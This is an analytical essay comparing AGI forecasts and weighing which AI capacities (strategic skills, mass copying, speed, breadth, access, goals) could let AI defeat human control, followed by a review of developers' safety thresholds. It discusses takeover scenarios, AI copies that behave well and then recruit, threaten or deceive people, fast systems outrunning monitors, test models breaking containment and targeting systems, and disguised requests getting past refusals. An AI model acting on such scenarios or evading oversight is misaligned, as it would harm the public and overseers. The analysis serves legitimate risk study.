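Forecasts of "AGI" or "superintelligence" can be about different events, though people often compare them as if they were about the same one. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about "weakly general AI" that requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. These tests require some breadth, but not superhuman skill or a large number of copies. A separate question about the "first general AI system" has harder tests, which include assembling a model car.

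In late July 2026, the forecasters' typical dates were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. Both dates come from the same website on the same day, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively, so the four-year gap is probably due mostly to the definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard, requiring an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Part of the gap between this forecast and Metaculus's 2028 comes from that assumption and from asking different people, rather than from the definition.

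Answers to the same question show more clearly how forecasts depend on who is asked. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting on other subjects.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone than any of these. Its "automated coder" could do all the programming at an AI company. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, used an earlier version called the "superhuman coder", which combined numbers, speed and skill. The company had to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, with each agent finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Such a system could reach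 the group's milestone but be useless at law or medicine, and so fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He and the institute's median expert could both be right if a system can master AI research decades before it masters every other profession. They would be much less likely to both be right if the successors soon learned the other professions.

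## Which capacity gives reason for concern

An AI that was good only at programming might still be dangerous. In most arguments for worrying about superintelligence, a single capacity would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In others, the danger comes from what people connect the machine to or the goals it pursues, rather than from its capacities.

### A few strategic skills

Bostrom's book lists six skills that would help a machine gain control of the world, and calls a machine's great superiority in one of them a *cognitive superpower*. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, names them as intelligence amplification (making itself or other AI more capable), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Music isn't on the list, presumably because a brilliant composer gains little control over anything else. The argument runs:

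1. A few skills are enough to gain control of other people's money, machines and decisions.
2. A machine could become far better than people at those skills.
3. So a machine could take control even if people stayed better at most other things.

At a conference in October 2026, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as particularly important in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions, NDTV reports. He didn't include mathematics, though he considers AI already "in many ways superintelligent" at it. He expects AI to get better at strategy if people give it tasks like running a company. That may take a while, because a company may need years to find out whether its strategy worked, whereas a computer can check a proof in minutes.

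The economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar argument from animals. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he points out that humans took over the planet even though chimps have better short-term memories and his rabbit is better at telling sounds apart. He bets that AI could defeat humanity now if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of everything needed to produce more AI. People would have to build or hand over most of these, and Smith suggests restricting at least one. He thinks AI's main advantages are speed and memory, and that it may never have much better judgement than the most thoughtful people. He and Turner agree that a machine needn't be better at everything, but Smith's machine might be no better than a good human strategist.

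Critics doubt the second premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that a system's success also depends on how hard it is to improve at a task, which Bostrom calls the task's *recalcitrance*. If an election is close to a coin toss, a much better mind will predict it only slightly better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good teams of forecasters with simple tools already predict almost as well as the available information allows.

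Hacking seems less limited in this way, because a working attack shows that the flaw it exploits is real. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they make cybersecurity the best-supported item on Turner's list. Persuasion may not require superhuman skill if the system can reach enough people. A system that talks to a million people and wins over one in 10,000 has a hundred helpers.

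### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superpowers at all. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* is about AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do:

1. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, so its owner could run a huge number of copies as soon as it was finished.
2. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.
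3. A skilled population about as large as humanity, or larger, could defeat humanity if its members worked together.
4. So AI could defeat humanity without any copy being cleverer than a person.

He leaves aside why the copies would want to, and simply assumes that they do. For the number of copies, he uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that the AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computers that trained the AI could run this many copies for a year:

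10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million

That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces.

The computation assumed for running the AI is reasonable for a large current model. A model that uses a trillion of its internal numbers for each token, at about two operations per number, needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to write 50 tokens a second. The training figure is a much bigger assumption, at 100,000 times the House ban bill's threshold for an "advanced" system. If human-level AI needed only 10²⁷ operations to train, the same calculation would give about 310,000 copies, and at 10²⁵ it would give 3,100. The first population could therefore be much smaller if such AI arrives early.

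But companies can own many more computers than they used to train one model. A million H100 chips, at Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could in theory run ten million copies at once, though chips rarely reach their full speed. Costs also fall, and if they fall fourfold a year, the cautious rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the money that runs 310,000 copies today would run over 300 million in five years.

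Karnofsky's copies fall short of superintelligence, but he suggests that each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. Ten million copies of the small Pythia models, which never solved a programming problem, wouldn't threaten anyone. His argument therefore requires expert rather than superhuman mastery, across a fairly wide range of tasks.

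Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop copies of an AI by switching off their computers. The copies could behave well until they were part of the whole economy, then recruit or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They could also deceive a company about what its own machines were doing. Running only a few copies might not be safe either, because one that broke into enough computers could multiply. He doesn't expect rival companies' AIs to keep one another in check if all of them side against people.

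The level of concern then depends almost entirely on whether the copies can coordinate in secret. Identical copies may find this easier than people do, since each can guess what the others will do. But because they are identical, investigators who catch one copy learn what to look for in all the rest, whereas a human conspirator who confesses can expose only the people he knows.

### Faster than anyone can respond

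A third argument concerns how quickly people can intervene:

1. A supervisor can prevent harm only by noticing a harmful action and stopping it before it takes effect.
2. A fast enough system can finish the action first.
3. So people can't control such a system by watching it, even if it is no more skilled than they are.

The program behind the crash of 2010 was much less skilled than its owners, and the fast prisoner in Vinge's essay is exactly as clever as his jailers. Software now helps people supervise AI. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitors took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is quick for people, but a mind running at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's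 range, would experience 18 minutes as 30 hours.

Scale can overwhelm supervisors in a similar way even when the machine isn't hostile. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of job applications. Somebody at the employer used to have to make each decision to reject a qualified woman or member of a minority, but software can repeat the same unfair decision thousands of times before anyone looks at the results.

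People can control a machine that thinks faster than they do if they can make it wait. A time lock on a safe works against a quick burglar as well as a slow one, and a bank can hold every large transfer until a clerk approves it. The second premise is therefore false for any action that somebody has thought to delay. But people often buy a system because it is fast, and a firm that adds a day's delay may lose customers to one that doesn't. Automatic monitors avoid most of the delay, but people have to trust them, and they require more computation. OpenAI's monitors add about 20% to the computation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

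Extra time helps a supervisor only if they can use it to tell good actions from bad ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argue that even a system that fully shared human intentions could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If a clerk can't tell whether a plan is harmful, giving her a month to study it doesn't help. A mind of much higher quality could therefore defeat supervision at any speed, while a fast but ordinary mind makes supervision laborious.

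### Many routes to the same end

Breadth matters because most goals can be reached in several ways, and a system that is competent at more tasks can try more of them. If each way has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, a system that can try six has a 47% chance of finding at least one that works, and a system that can try twenty has an 88% chance. So a system that is competent at many tasks may be more likely to reach its goal than one that is brilliant at a single task.

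Bostrom's six skills can also substitute for one another. A machine that can't hack into a company might earn enough money to buy access, and one that can't do research might persuade researchers to do it. Breadth also removes the need for accomplices, since a single system can have the skills of a chemist, a programmer and a forger. A criminal who needs those skills from others has to approach three people, and if each has a 30% chance of refusing and calling the police, the plan has only about a one in three chance of surviving.

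*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that one agent with every human skill would on average outperform any individual, because nobody can learn more than a small part of what people know. But it might not outperform humanity as a whole. A society defending itself against such a machine would have at least as wide a range of skills. The machine's advantage would be having all its skills in one place, so it wouldn't need to coordinate many people to use them.

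The calculation above also overstates the danger if the routes share a requirement. If all twenty need an internet connection and the machine doesn't have one, its chance of success is zero, however many skills it has. Someone who wants to contain a broad system should therefore look for requirements that every route shares and spend less effort on blocking routes one by one. This works only while the system is denied what the routes require, and the system often needs the same thing to be useful.

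### What the machine is connected to

Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that a mind's means of affecting the world matter more than its intelligence. Sotos calls the mind a *central system* and those means, which include weapons, laboratories and even words, *peripheral systems*. A mind needs at least one peripheral system to harm anyone, and if that system is powerful, the mind doesn't have to be clever. Stalin wasn't superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos argues that the same brain in Switzerland could not have killed a million people in two years.

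He argues that the peripheral systems that could end civilisation already exist and that people control them. Because a superintelligence has to be excellent at nearly everything, he says, software that is excellent only at biology must come first. People using such savants will therefore pose almost every threat before a superintelligence can. He concludes that the world should first secure the dangerous systems and worry about savants, and that a superintelligence would at first be one more mind able to do what many people can already do.

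He puts numbers on the last point. If *N* independent people each have a chance *P* of ending civilisation in any year, its median remaining lifetime in years is:

ln 0.5 ÷ (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to do it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any given year, the median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding one more such mind, human or artificial, shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more mind shortens it by less than seven hours.

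These small effects depend on giving the machine the same odds as a biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance each year, which he counts as about 50,000 extra biologists. In the world with 3,000 biologists, adding this machine cuts civilisation's median survival in his formula from 231 years to about 13, so the machine matters a great deal. He replies that 50,000 dangerous people are nearer and more likely than software that wants to kill everyone, and suggests from counts of published papers that there may be 180,000. But 180,000 people with those odds would give civilisation a median of 3.8 years, and only about a 14% chance of surviving the 11 years since his count ended in 2015. Either most of them couldn't do it or they are much less likely to try than he assumes. In both cases people pose less danger than his figures imply, so a machine could add proportionally more.

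A superintelligence might also invent new weapons, or talk people into connecting it to existing ones. Sotos accepts this but notes that even a machine that thinks extremely fast would need time to do it. If its plan required a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world, people would have a "vulnerability window" to interfere while the machine built them. Defenders can lengthen that window by controlling the materials. This seems to be the best part of his case, and it applies whether the machine's advantage is speed, numbers or skill.

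### Capability and power

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do in a test, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. They argue that harm requires power, and that an AI's power depends mainly on what people and institutions allow it to do. Since that can be limited, they conclude that people should worry less about how fast capability grows and more about where they use AI. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that a system can't remove such limits by improving its own design.

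Even a poor AI system can be harmful if people give it enough power. For example, a mediocre program could cause a disaster if a hospital let it change prescriptions. An opinion article from the South African technology site ITWeb argues that unreliable AI can cause major harm when it has access, authority and too little oversight. It advises people investigating an AI that has supposedly "gone rogue" to look for excessive permissions and exposed passwords.

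AI can use its capabilities to gain power, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and they used their hacking skills to get access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this was a failure of containment, which ordinary security can fix, and they consider it not particularly hard to control AI that doesn't share human goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly supports them. OpenAI now trains its leading models on computers with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But OpenAI, a leading developer, learned to do this only after an attack on another company.

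People also have reasons to give AI power voluntarily. Karnofsky expects them to put it in charge of company decisions, vehicles and perhaps military drones because this is profitable, and each step may look sensible at the time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) traces human power to mental abilities combined with inherited culture and technology. Neither a genius nor a machine could build a particle collider alone on an island, but current models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have much of that inheritance.

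### Goals

Some people think goals matter more than any capacity. The same skill at finding software flaws can help a company repair its programs or a thief break into them. On this view, an AI is safe at any level of capability if its goals match people's, and otherwise becomes more dangerous with each new ability.

Astra offers some evidence that bad behaviour can fall as capability rises. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets in the surrounding computer systems. The tests simulated the evaluation and left out the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra, the better hacker, never did. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of the document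 that describes how its models should behave in October 2026, but said that current models don't yet fully live up to it.

Passing a test is less reassuring when a system has many copies. A model that passes a hundred tests in a row could still misbehave about 3% of the time, and at that rate 600 out of 20,000 agents would misbehave. Speed also adds to the risk, because an agent that makes a thousand decisions an hour has more chances to make a bad one. So even if an AI's goals decide whether a capacity is harmful, those goals have to be closer to perfect when the AI is faster or has more copies. An AI could also recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

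People can still misuse an AI that has good goals. An AI that does what its user wants will help a criminal unless it also has reasons to refuse. OpenAI therefore treats misuse and a model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers, with separate safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests that had been disguised or reworded to get past its rules, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a big improvement, but someone who keeps rewording a refused request may still get a version through.

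### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies have to act before philosophers agree on which capacity matters, so they set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on particular abilities, such as expert virology and fully automated AI research. It points out that an AI might not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes, yet still threaten national security.

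OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mostly follows this approach. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" level in three areas:

| Level | What the model can do | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic training real help in making a known threat | Skill at helping |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat without human help | Skill and independence |
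| Cybersecurity, High | Remove the limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating them | Skill that allows scale |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Attack many well-protected systems through unknown flaws, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack, without human guidance | Skill and independence |
| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Amount of useful work |
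| Self-improvement, Critical | Surpass human research scientists, or cause a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Skill, or rate of progress |

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's lower level mainly covers more attacks of existing kinds, while the higher level, Critical, covers new kinds. So OpenAI treats a gain in quality as worse than a gain in scale. Neither of the two conditions for Critical mentions speed. Read literally, they would cover a model that took a year to find a way into the systems, and also Astra, which OpenAI placed at this level in September 2026.

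Self-improvement is the exception, because the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level concerns only how soon the next generation of models arrives. A company could meet it with better ideas, faster models or more copies. OpenAI includes a rate because new dangers could appear before people had time to find and deal with them. This extends the earlier argument about supervision from a single machine to a research programme. Anthropic also uses both kinds of threshold. Its CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons concern what a model can do, while its threshold for AI research concerns a rate of progress.

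The ability in Karnofsky's scenario gets less attention. OpenAI's framework describes "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, but lists it among subjects that need more research and gives it no High or Critical level.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 and doesn't seem to have published a finished version by early December. Its practice has already moved towards the arguments about access. Since November, it has said that it judges at each stage whether its protections are enough for a model's "capabilities and access" together. The same skilled model can therefore need different safeguards on a sealed computer than on an employee's laptop.

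Altman and Brockman have also proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could raise this limit as safety methods improve. The main measure would be *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A lower figure means better predictions. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step.

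A model's perplexity is also the same whether it runs on a slow chip or a fast one, and whether its owner runs one copy or ten million. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore restrain the kind of mind that people can't understand, but not Karnofsky's population of ordinary ones. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests, and to decide which companies may pass the first limit mainly by how well they can monitor their models.
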